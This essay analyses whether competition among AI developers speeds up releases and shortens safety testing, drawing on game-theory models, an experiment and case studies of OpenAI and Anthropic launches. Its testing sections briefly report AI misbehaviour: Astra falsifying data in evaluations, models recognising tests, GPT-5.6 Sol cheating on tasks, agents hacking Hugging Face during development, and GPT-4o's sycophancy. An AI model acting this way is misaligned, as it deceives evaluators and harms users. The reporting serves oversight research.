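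Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for the speed of development. Their two firms care only about profit, and each can choose any speed from a standstill to full speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily in the background. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if this risk is low, but keep pace with safety research out of self-interest if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Patient firms are more likely to keep to the safe pace because they put more value on the future profits they could lose.

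The same two firms find restraint harder when they can hide their progress. If a firm's new abilities become visible only when it deploys them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can never start again. When the danger is high, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but would rather stop second and keep the better technology. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, one can stop first, knowing the other will follow. But if firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium.

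Given these results, Amodei's plan to let outside evaluators into the companies could do more than catch safety failures. If rivals trusted the evaluators' reports, a company could slow down with less fear that the others were secretly speeding up.

### Waiting for a rival to find the faults

The timing of a release does not necessarily show whether a company is impatient or prudent. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two companies that have each built a system without knowing whether it is safe. In the first of two periods, each company can release its system or keep testing it. Release shows for certain whether the system is safe, while testing finds a fault only some of the time. A company that releases an unsafe system pays damages and withdraws it. The first company to release a safe system keeps more than half the market after its rival enters.

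The companies either rush or wait, depending on the numbers. In one case where they rush, testing would catch every fault, so waiting is clearly sensible. There is a 52 per cent chance that the systems are unsafe, and they are so alike that either both are safe or neither is. Damages equal one period's profit from the whole market, and both periods count equally. In units of that profit, each company expects to earn 0.24 if both wait and 0.22 if both release immediately.

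- If the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, releasing pays better whatever the rival does. Both companies release and end up with 0.22.
- If it keeps 55 per cent, a company does best to release if it expects its rival to release, and to wait if it expects its rival to wait. Choi and colleagues call the hasty outcome a race driven by the fear of missing out.
- If it keeps 52 per cent, both companies wait.

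In another case, testing catches only 80 per cent of faults, the chance that the systems are unsafe is higher, at 56 per cent, and the first mover's share is back at 60 per cent. One company releases, and the other waits and learns from its rival's experience whether its own system is safe. The company that waits expects to earn 0.176, against 0.144 for the one that releases first. If the chance that the systems are unsafe rises to 60 per cent, neither company releases, because each would rather let the other go first. Together they would earn slightly more if one of them released.

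The company that waits in these examples is leaving its rival's customers to discover the faults, though it might describe itself as careful. Choi and colleagues also find a motive for waiting when the two systems have nothing in common, because the rival may fail and withdraw, leaving the whole market to the company that waited.

The timing of a release helps distinguish a company that relies on its rival's experience from a prudent one. The first would probably release soon after the rival's model has proved harmless, even if its own tests have turned up nothing new. A prudent company would probably wait for its own results, and would also be willing to delay when it is ahead and has no rival's release to learn from.

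The model works only if a company can withdraw an unsafe system before it does lasting damage. A company could plausibly do that with a chatbot on its own computers, but not with a system whose weights anyone can download or one that causes a catastrophe in its first week.

### More companies in the race

Adding a third company to Qi's game moves the first release even earlier, from 0.72 to 0.28 when r = 0.1. The leader keeps its 60 per cent and the two followers split the rest, so coming second is worth half as much as before. Much of this shift follows from the assumption that a newcomer takes nothing from the leader. Fudenberg and Tirole also warned that their equal-profit result does not hold in general for larger groups.

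*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide their resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of being first to AGI, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. When more firms split the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The model holds total resources fixed as firms are added, but a new developer in the real industry usually brings new money.

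When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an article by the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". By this account, executives who warn about AI while building it need not be hypocrites. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm may ask for regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to cut back on safety. By that reasoning, the companies' calls for a slowdown in 2026 could be sincere even if they were self-interested.

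Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the hurry comes from competition and how much from impatience. The model covers the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when three companies race, but would last 69 under a common limit on research. At racing speed, an extra month of delay would lower the cumulative risk measure by 0.083, yet the companies do not wait. One reason is that each company counts only the third of the danger it adds that falls on itself. Together with discounting, this accounts for less than a tenth of the gap. Gan attributes the rest to competition for the commercial prize.

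Gan takes the 18 months from a published scenario and sets the strength of competition so that companies choose that speed. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be if companies raced that fast, assuming that they discount the future by only 0.25 per cent a month. By the same arithmetic, impatience alone could produce that speed if companies discounted the future by about 2.8 per cent a month, which makes a dollar next year worth about 72 cents today. That rate would be extreme for Google, but it isn't obviously extreme for a start-up that may run out of money, so the short-term explanation remains possible for the companies to which people most often apply it.

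The two studies also bear on Anthropic's hope that its example will change its rivals' behaviour. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should respond by slowing down. In Gan's model they slow down only partly, and one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Gan is also sceptical of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so each company would still gain as much from hurrying.

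### An experiment with 338 players

All of these models assume that companies calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, instead recorded how people behaved in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. Each player acted as a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved it forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player in front at the end won 100 units, which tied players shared.

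Unsafe moves carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds the player had played unsafely. For a player who never played safe, it was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The researchers' two main preregistered predictions were that players would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's general attitude to risk would predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither. The rules of the game may partly explain the first result, because a first unsafe move was well worth making in both groups. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always play safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, that player wins outright and expects about 103 units in the 60 per cent group and 99 in the 90 per cent group.

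The finding that received the most attention came from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers designed after seeing their predictions fail. For a player who had just played safe and was in an average position in the race, a rival's unsafe move in one round multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply in the next by about 1.9. That would raise a 50 per cent chance of an unsafe move to about 66 per cent. In the type of statistical model the researchers had preregistered, the odds were multiplied by only about 1.3, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The evidence that falling behind makes players less careful, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still, because the effect is significant in only some versions of the analysis.

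The figures also don't prove that one player's move caused the other's. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that both players' choices depend on everything that has happened in the race so far.

An experiment with people playing for small sums can show that a race may produce tit-for-tat haste without investors, sales targets or a board, which counts against the idea that such pressures are necessary. It provides little evidence about whether executives react to a rival, or how strongly. Executives have months to decide, advisers who can work out the odds and a reputation to protect, and they can call their competitors. An unsafe release can also hurt the public, whereas in the experiment the risk of a setback fell only on the player who made the unsafe moves. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, who later had AI models play the same game, say in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) that it does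 not fully model a real AI company, but they value it because it lets researchers change one condition at a time.

### Is hurrying in the companies' interest?

In the game theory, companies hurry because the payoffs are assumed to make hurrying worthwhile. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that many people building AI very fast does not show that speed is their best selfish move, though observers often infer that it does. She compares the situation to several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. A city can't tell whether its own horse contains treasure or soldiers by watching the others pull theirs.

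Grace's point matters because companies use the race as an excuse for putting other people at risk. If speed is each company's best move, asking one of them to slow down alone is of little use. If it isn't, a company that makes this excuse is mistaken and may be giving up too soon on persuading its rivals.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual name for the situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The example from Choi and colleagues has that structure when the first mover keeps 60 per cent of the market, but not at 55 per cent, because a company that expected its rival to wait would then want to wait too. The companies may rush in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the launches can't tell which case it is. At 55 per cent, though, a believable assurance that its rival will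 wait would be enough to stop a company from rushing.

The companies could also be wrong about how much an early release helps them. Managers may overrate being first because they remember how ChatGPT took off, or they may copy a competitor who is equally unsure. To show that releasing early helps, a researcher would have to find that companies lost customers permanently when they released a comparable model a few months late.

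## Do rivals' launches decide when models come out?

In the game-theory models, each company chooses its release date with its rival in mind. Real launch dates seem to fit, because competing developers often launch within days of each other, and commentators tend to treat the second launch as an answer to the first. Some of the best-known pairs are:

| First event | Second event | Days between |
|---|---|---|
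| OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public, 30 November 2022 | Google announces its chatbot Bard, 6 February 2023 | 68 |
| OpenAI presents GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | Google's developer conference begins, 14 May 2024 | 1 |
| Google releases Gemini 3, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, 5 February 2026 | 0 |
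| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 7 |
| Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, 1 September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 2 |

The February dates come from Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026), and the April dates come from Wondrasek's *Multi-Model Month*. The September dates come from AWS (2026) for Anthropic's launch and Willison's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) for OpenAI's.

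Even the most famous pair of launches, ChatGPT and Bard, is hard to interpret. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", because it still had a lot of problems. If he was counting from ChatGPT's debut, that is about when Google did open Bard to the public, in March 2023, but if he was counting from Bard's debut, ChatGPT made Google launch a few months sooner.

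OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's conference, which suggests that it had its rival in mind, but the date doesn't show whether the launch was early or late. Google announces its conference months ahead, so OpenAI had plenty of time to aim for that day. It could have rushed an unfinished model or held a finished one until the day when it would draw the most attention away from Google.

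### How often launches would coincide by chance

Suppose that companies ignore each other and that a launch is equally likely on any day. An investor's chart of data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, puts the median gap between one frontier release and the next at 11 days. Half the gaps are shorter than the median, which is why the natural logarithm of 2 appears in the rate:

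rate = ln 2 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.063 launches a day

A launch within three days of another falls in a six-day window, three days on each side. The chance of at least one other launch in that window is

1 − e^(−0.063 × 6) ≈ 0.31

At a rate of about 23 launches a year, about 31 per cent would fall within three days of another launch even if companies ignored their rivals' launch dates. That is about seven launches a year, one or two of which would share a day with another. Anyone who lists suspicious pairs picks out those seven and leaves out the other sixteen.

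The answer depends heavily on what counts as a launch. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* uses a wider list of 223 language models that ten developers released between June 2018 and July 2026. Applying the same formula to its counts gives very different results:

| Launches counted | Number | Chance of another within three days |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis data, median gap of 11 days | about 23 a year | 31% |
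| Keenable's list, 2023 | 21 | 29% |
| Keenable's list, 2024 | 55 | 59% |
| Keenable's list, 2025 | 84 | 75% |
| Only models that took the outright benchmark lead, 2018–2026 | 27 in eight years | 5% |

The last figure is probably too low for recent years because it spreads the 27 models evenly over the whole period. The others are slightly too high as a measure of rivalry because they include a company's own launches. If the ten developers on Keenable's list released equally often, excluding a company's own launches would lower the 2025 figure from 75 to 71 per cent. Some trackers are even broader, such as Evertune's, which lists Google's expansion of advertisements in its AI search to ten more countries alongside new models.

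The wider count has one release every four days, which makes several of the famous pairs of launches look ordinary. Wondrasek describes April 2026 as a month of convergence because five developers launched within four weeks without coordinating, but at that rate the expected number of releases in four weeks is seven.

A launch on the same day is more striking, because with a median gap of 11 days it would happen by chance to only about 6 per cent of launches, or 8 per cent if companies launch only on working days. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* describes OpenAI's announcement on 5 February as timed to coincide exactly with Anthropic's. That may be right, and it would mean that OpenAI knew of Anthropic's plan. But 5 February was also three days before the Super Bowl, the biggest event of the year for American advertisers, so both companies could have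 chosen the date for that reason, without either reacting to the other.

### A response need not be quick

In theory, a company responding to a rival's launch may wait a month or more, so a short gap between launches may not be a useful sign of a response. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models two firms that each take the other into account when timing their releases. In equilibrium they never release in the same month. When a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of annual revenue, each firm releases one to two months after its rival, and the lead changes hands eight to twelve times a year. When a release costs 4 to 6 per cent, each waits five or six months. On this theory, the 23-day gap between Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 looks more like a response than the two-day gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra.

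A crowded week may also be a bad time to launch. *Racing to Release* (2026) is a statistical study of derivative models on Hugging Face, which people make by adapting somebody else's model. Models released among many competitors tended to get less recognition from the site's users, as did those released later. If frontier models are similar, a company that expects a rival's launch has a reason to go first but also a reason to wait for a quieter week. The result is only a correlation, though, and it may not apply to a product as well known as ChatGPT, whose new versions get attention whenever they launch.

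*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), the closest thing to a statistical study of frontier launches, measures how investors reacted to 29 launches by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Around those dates, shares that usually move with AI stocks did better than other shares. Investors evidently think launches matter, but share prices cannot show whether a launch by Google changed when OpenAI released a model.

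A direct test would count how many launches fall in the week after a rival's and compare the result with chance. With a median gap of 11 days between launches, chance alone would put about 36 per cent of them in that week. If responses to rivals raised the true share to 50 per cent, an analyst would need about 70 launches, or three years' worth, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Keenable's list has more launches, but at its 2025 rate, 80 per cent would follow another within a week by chance, so the effect of responses to rivals would be hard to detect. With so few launches to analyse, the details of individual cases provide better evidence.

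### GPT-5.2 and the "code red"

In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On 1 December Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported from its own sources that he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and that other projects would have to wait. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

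Two press reports suggest that competition affected GPT-5.2's release date, but only the first says that OpenAI moved it forward. 9to5Mac wrote that the code red would reportedly bring the next upgrade to ChatGPT sooner than expected. It cited Tom Warren of The Verge, whose sources said that OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.2 on 9 December as its first response to Gemini 3. The other report, by Sam Schechner and colleagues at the Wall Street Journal, appears in Low's (2025) post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Their sources said that executives overruled some employees who had asked to delay the release so that the company could improve the model.

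OpenAI denied rushing the release. VentureBeat quotes Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, as saying the code red was "not the reason it's coming out this week in particular". Max Schwarzer, who leads the team that refines models after their main training, said "this specific week we talked about many months ago". Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025) reports that executives also denied the model was a response to Gemini 3.

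Schwarzer's statement contradicts the claim that OpenAI brought the date forward, unless managers had only discussed that week as one possibility. It doesn't contradict the Wall Street Journal's report, because managers could have chosen the week months earlier, then seen Gemini 3 and refused a delay they would otherwise have granted. In that case, the staff would have lost extra time because of competition, even though the date never changed.

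OpenAI had reasons to deny rushing the model, whether or not it had. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that, on the day of the launch, a new lawsuit blamed ChatGPT for contributing to a murder and suicide in Connecticut. Admitting that executives had cut short the work on a model would have helped the people suing the company. The employees who spoke to the press may have had their own motives, since they had lost the argument.

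The memo can't have caused OpenAI to build GPT-5.2, whatever effect it had on the release date. Kahn reports that outside customers had been testing the model for "several weeks" by 11 December and infers that OpenAI had completed it before the code red. VentureBeat reports that the model's knowledge stops at 31 August 2025, eleven weeks before Gemini 3 came out, which also suggests that work began before the memo. The customers may have had an early version that OpenAI went on improving, which would explain why some staff still wanted more time. But no company could have built such a model from scratch in the ten days after the memo.

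The choice of date is less certain. Goldman reports that Altman told staff in the memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, so managers had picked at least the week by 1 December. If a rival changed their plans, it was probably Google, in the thirteen days between the launch of Gemini 3 and the memo. Altman may have decided on the code red and the new date together, in which case the memo announced a change of date that Gemini 3 had caused. OpenAI's release schedules from early November would show whether the release was already planned for the second week of December, in which case Schwarzer was right, or for a later date, in which case The Verge's sources were.

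A short gap between releases is weaker evidence of a rushed response to a rival than it seems. GPT-5.1 came 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 came only 29 days after GPT-5.1. But Simo told Axios that OpenAI works on several versions at once, and projects that started months apart can finish in the same month.

### What the code red changed besides the date

The code red, an alert planned to last eight weeks, delayed the launch of most of OpenAI's other projects. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that Altman postponed advertising, new shopping features and, to a lesser extent, AI agents, all of which the company had been counting on for revenue. A manager who cared only about the next quarter's income would probably not have delayed them. Altman gave up some near-term revenue to protect ChatGPT's position, which was worth more to OpenAI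 over several years, although the threat he was responding to was only two weeks old.

The memo probably also affected what OpenAI trained its models to do. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman wanted "better use of user signals", meaning data on which of two answers users prefer, and said OpenAI should be at the top of LM Arena. The company had relied on such data for GPT-4o, despite warnings from some staff that too much of it could make a model unsafe. GPT-4o became very popular, but it was so flattering that families have accused it of feeding users' delusions. OpenAI says it has since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A list of release dates would not show a return to user signals under pressure from Google, though that could matter more for safety than a launch a week or two early.

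The response to Gemini 3 also fits a policy Altman already had. Kahn and colleagues quote him as saying "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen" and report earlier code reds over DeepSeek and Claude. After the GPT-5.2 launch, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's figures less than the company had feared. He still defended the alert, saying that a company should deal with a competitive threat quickly, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025). If OpenAI's settled policy is to answer every serious rival immediately, a hurried launch can result from both the policy and the pressure of that month.

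Altman has admitted to such a response at least once. In January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, he wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The remark made OpenAI look energetic when investors were worried about cheap Chinese models. When OpenAI issued its denial over GPT-5.2 in December, it faced lawsuits that accused it of haste. Both statements suited the company, but the denial is weaker evidence than the admission.

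### Astra, two days after Fable

The launches of September 2026 also show the difference between building a model and choosing when to release it. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes several companies that had already tried Astra in their own work, including the law-software firm Harvey and the trading firm Jane Street. OpenAI had therefore built the model before Anthropic released Fable 5.1, so Anthropic's launch could at most have changed the day Astra came out.

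Safety concerns had already made Astra's launch date uncertain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on the model because of concerns about its hacking abilities. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* adds that the delays included a two-week pause in some training and that, by 2 September, OpenAI had promised only that Astra would arrive "soon". A company with a finished model and no announced date can easily launch a few days earlier when a rival does, but it could equally well finish its safeguards that week by coincidence. If launches were timed at random with a median gap of 11 days, 22 per cent would fall within two days of another.

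OpenAI also opened Astra to only a limited set of organisations on the first day and planned to add everyone else over the following days. A staged release can be a precaution, but it also makes the announcement easier to reschedule, because the company doesn't need to be ready to serve all its customers at once.

The matching prices of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are weak evidence that OpenAI hurried out a reply to Anthropic. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that both companies charged $10 per million units of text going in and $50 per million coming out. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 kept the base price of its predecessor, which Anthropic had released in June, so OpenAI could have copied that price at any time in the summer. The match shows that OpenAI was watching a competitor, but not that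 it was reacting to the launch on 1 September.

OpenAI's launch page compares Astra with Fable 5.1, even on some of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI's staff either ran those tests on Fable 5.1 within two days or added the results later. eWeek says neither company compared the two models directly at launch, which supports the second possibility.

Anthropic may have been the one reacting. OpenAI had told the public that Astra was coming, so Anthropic had good reason to launch first and lead for a few days. Preemption by Anthropic would produce the same two launch dates as a reply by OpenAI. Fable 5.1 was available through Amazon's cloud service on launch day, which Anthropic must have arranged beforehand. Anthropic therefore probably did not choose the date overnight, but it could still have chosen it with Astra in mind. It was also preparing to list its shares, which gave it another reason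 to have a strong model on sale.

### Launches that drew no answer

A major launch often doesn't lead competitors with a nearly finished model to release it sooner, which would happen regularly if rivals' launches decided release dates. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and its next flagship, Muse Spark, a year later. GPT-5, Gemini 3 and several versions of Claude came out in between, and Meta responded by hiring rather than by releasing a flagship. Goldman mentions that dozens of leading OpenAI researchers had left for Meta's new laboratory and for the start-up Thinking Machines. Meta was under at least as much competitive pressure as OpenAI, but it had no model to bring forward.

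Google's full response to ChatGPT was slow for the same reason. Bard came out within months, but Google had to merge its two AI divisions under Demis Hassabis before it could match OpenAI's models on standard tests, which it did with the first Gemini in December 2023. Kahn and colleagues recount that an embarrassing failure of Gemini's image generator soon overshadowed the model.

Some models come out soon after a rival's, yet nobody seems to regard them as a response. Gemini 3 came out six days after GPT-5.1, while GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3. Yet the accounts of the code red in Fortune and the Wall Street Journal treat Gemini 3 as the result of Google's long recovery. They are probably right, since Google released the model in a large share of its products on the first day, which takes preparation. Observers looked for a reaction in December because they knew about Altman's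 memo. Most models follow another within a month, so without the memo the timing of GPT-5.2 would not have stood out.

Competition could have a considerable effect on timing even if companies did not respond to particular launches. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that a developer recovers much of a model's enormous cost in the few months before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. If that period would have lasted four months, each week of delay shortens it by about 6 per cent. The company cannot make up the lost time later, because the period ends when rivals release something as good, regardless of when the company launched. A developer therefore has reason to release each model as soon as it can, regardless of when its rivals last launched. Launch dates across the industry could then look random even if competition led every company to release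 its models sooner.

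## Has competition shortened safety testing?

If competition makes developers release each model as soon as they can, it may shorten pre-release testing, which takes up much of the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Insiders at OpenAI told newspapers in 2024 and 2025 that the company had rushed its tests. Both times OpenAI replied that the tests were good enough.

### From six months to less than a week

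The usual baseline is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI wrote the following month that it had spent more than six months after training making the model safer and better aligned, so that period included fixing problems as well as testing for them. According to Windows Central, a person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

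GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some safety staff felt pressured to rush the new tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the tests took one week.

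A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also anonymous, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had held rehearsals and lined up human evaluators in different cities. In April, the representative and company leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

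The fallback plan made a short test less risky, but it also suggests that OpenAI's leaders cared more about the launch date than about which version they launched. That would make sense if they wanted to launch before Google's conference the next day, though any fixed launch date would have shortened the tests in the same way.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's safety tests, gives a much longer period for a different kind of testing. OpenAI says more than 100 outside "red teamers", who try to provoke harmful behaviour, worked on successive versions from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. Both accounts can be true, because the single week covered only the tests under the Preparedness Framework.

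The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* notes that the newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the company's testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources described the tests as less thorough and attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models (train them further on specialised data) to see how much they could help with biological weapons. The newspaper reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models.

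OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems work, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, which had access to o3 before release, said it tested the model for three weeks and warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal more.

These figures aren't comparable because they measure different things. GPT-4's six months cover all of OpenAI's work after training, GPT-4o's week covers one set of tests, and o3's figure is the time some individual testers had. Insiders who had worked on several models said that testing had become less thorough, which is better evidence of a decline than the figures are. But GPT-4 is the only model in this record with a figure close to six months, and without it there is no clear trend.

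### Safety documents that came after the model

OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card on 8 August 2024, 87 days after presenting the model. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model before release. Swan also criticises Meta for publishing a vague document on Llama 4 and xAI for publishing none on Grok 3. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the cutting edge.

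Publishing a safety report after a model's release is weak evidence that the company shortened its testing. Staff who are short of time can postpone the report more easily than the tests, because few customers are waiting for it. The delay still matters because outsiders can't object to gaps in the testing before people start using the model.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on launch day, 3 September. Six days later, it expanded the card's discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. On 22 September, it corrected some health results from a misconfigured test. A legal deadline can make companies publish on time without giving them more time to check the results.

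### Outside evaluators in 2026

Some outside evaluators told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that by the summer of 2026 they had days instead of weeks to test a model. They often shared a single connection to the model, with a limit on how much they could use it, so they couldn't make up for the lost days by running more tests per day.

Costs had risen too, because harder tests use more computing power. One company wanted a hacking test based on unpublished security flaws. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation firm EquiStamp, told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

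The few published details show how much access varies:

| Model | Outside evaluator | Version tested | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | METR | An earlier version | Three weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | An early version, then another two days later | At most 12 days before release |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, summer 2026 | METR | The final version and one without safeguards | Not stated |
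| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | A near-final version | Three days |

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, could not reach a firm conclusion about either Claude Opus 4.6 or Astra. It received Opus 4.6 on 24 January, according to the system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Ivanov reports that this was partly because the model so often recognised that it was being tested. Apollo thought Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were weak evidence of good alignment, because testing time was limited and the model was aware of being tested.

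Extra days of testing would not have solved every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a person. The model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure reliable.

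A company may give outside evaluators little time but still test a model at length itself. Apollo had three days with Astra at the end of the schedule, which OpenAI had already delayed by pausing parts of its work over the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI may have spent most of the extra time on its own tests and safeguards.

Evaluators' weak bargaining position may also partly explain why testing periods are short. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies supply access and computing credit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill may get a short testing period even if the company has no close rival.

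Evaluators also have more models to test. Apollo's list has three entries for OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2024 and seven in 2025. By early July 2026 it had six for that year, including one for a Meta model, and two of the six models came out on 5 February. If an evaluator's staff doesn't grow as fast as the number of releases, each model gets less attention. Competition could therefore shorten outside testing by making releases more frequent, even if no manager cut a test short to beat a rival.

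### Other reasons for shorter tests

Companies can also have reasons for shorter tests that have little to do with rivals. Each explanation makes different predictions, which outsiders could check if companies published the right figures:

| Explanation | Prediction | Useful figures |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Managers set the launch date before testing and refuse more time when a rival is close | Date of that decision; requests for more time |
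| Automated tests | Fewer days, but as many tests as before or more | Number of test runs; staff hours |
| Smaller steps between models | Short tests for minor updates and long ones for large advances | Testing time beside the gain in ability |
| Testing during training | Earlier start dates, and a final check that finds little new | Start date, end date and version tested |
| Staged release | Testing goes on after launch, and bad results stop access from widening | Dates of each stage; faults found between them |

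Automation explains some of the change. In its three days with Astra, Apollo ran a simulated research task 10,000 times and a control version another 20,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 runs. With only 100 runs, the chance of seeing this at least once would have been about 16 per cent. A few days of automated tests can therefore reveal rare behaviour that people working by hand for weeks might miss.

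However, running the same scenario many more times can't show whether a model would behave differently if it didn't suspect it was being tested. Evaluators have to design new scenarios for that, which takes thought as well as computing power. AI can speed up this work too. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's estimate that AI agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day. If testing sped up threefold, GPT-4's six months would shrink to two, which is still far longer than a week.

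The case for smaller steps is strongest for minor updates. OpenAI did not repeat its safety tests for the "pro" setting of GPT-5, on the grounds that results for the standard model were a good guide. It can't make the same argument about Astra, which it called a significant step up in hacking ability and its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The argument also doesn't fit the wider trend in late 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

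Testing during training can shorten the final check without reducing the total amount of testing. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that early tests are necessary anyway. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during development, so a check on the finished model would have come too late to prevent it.

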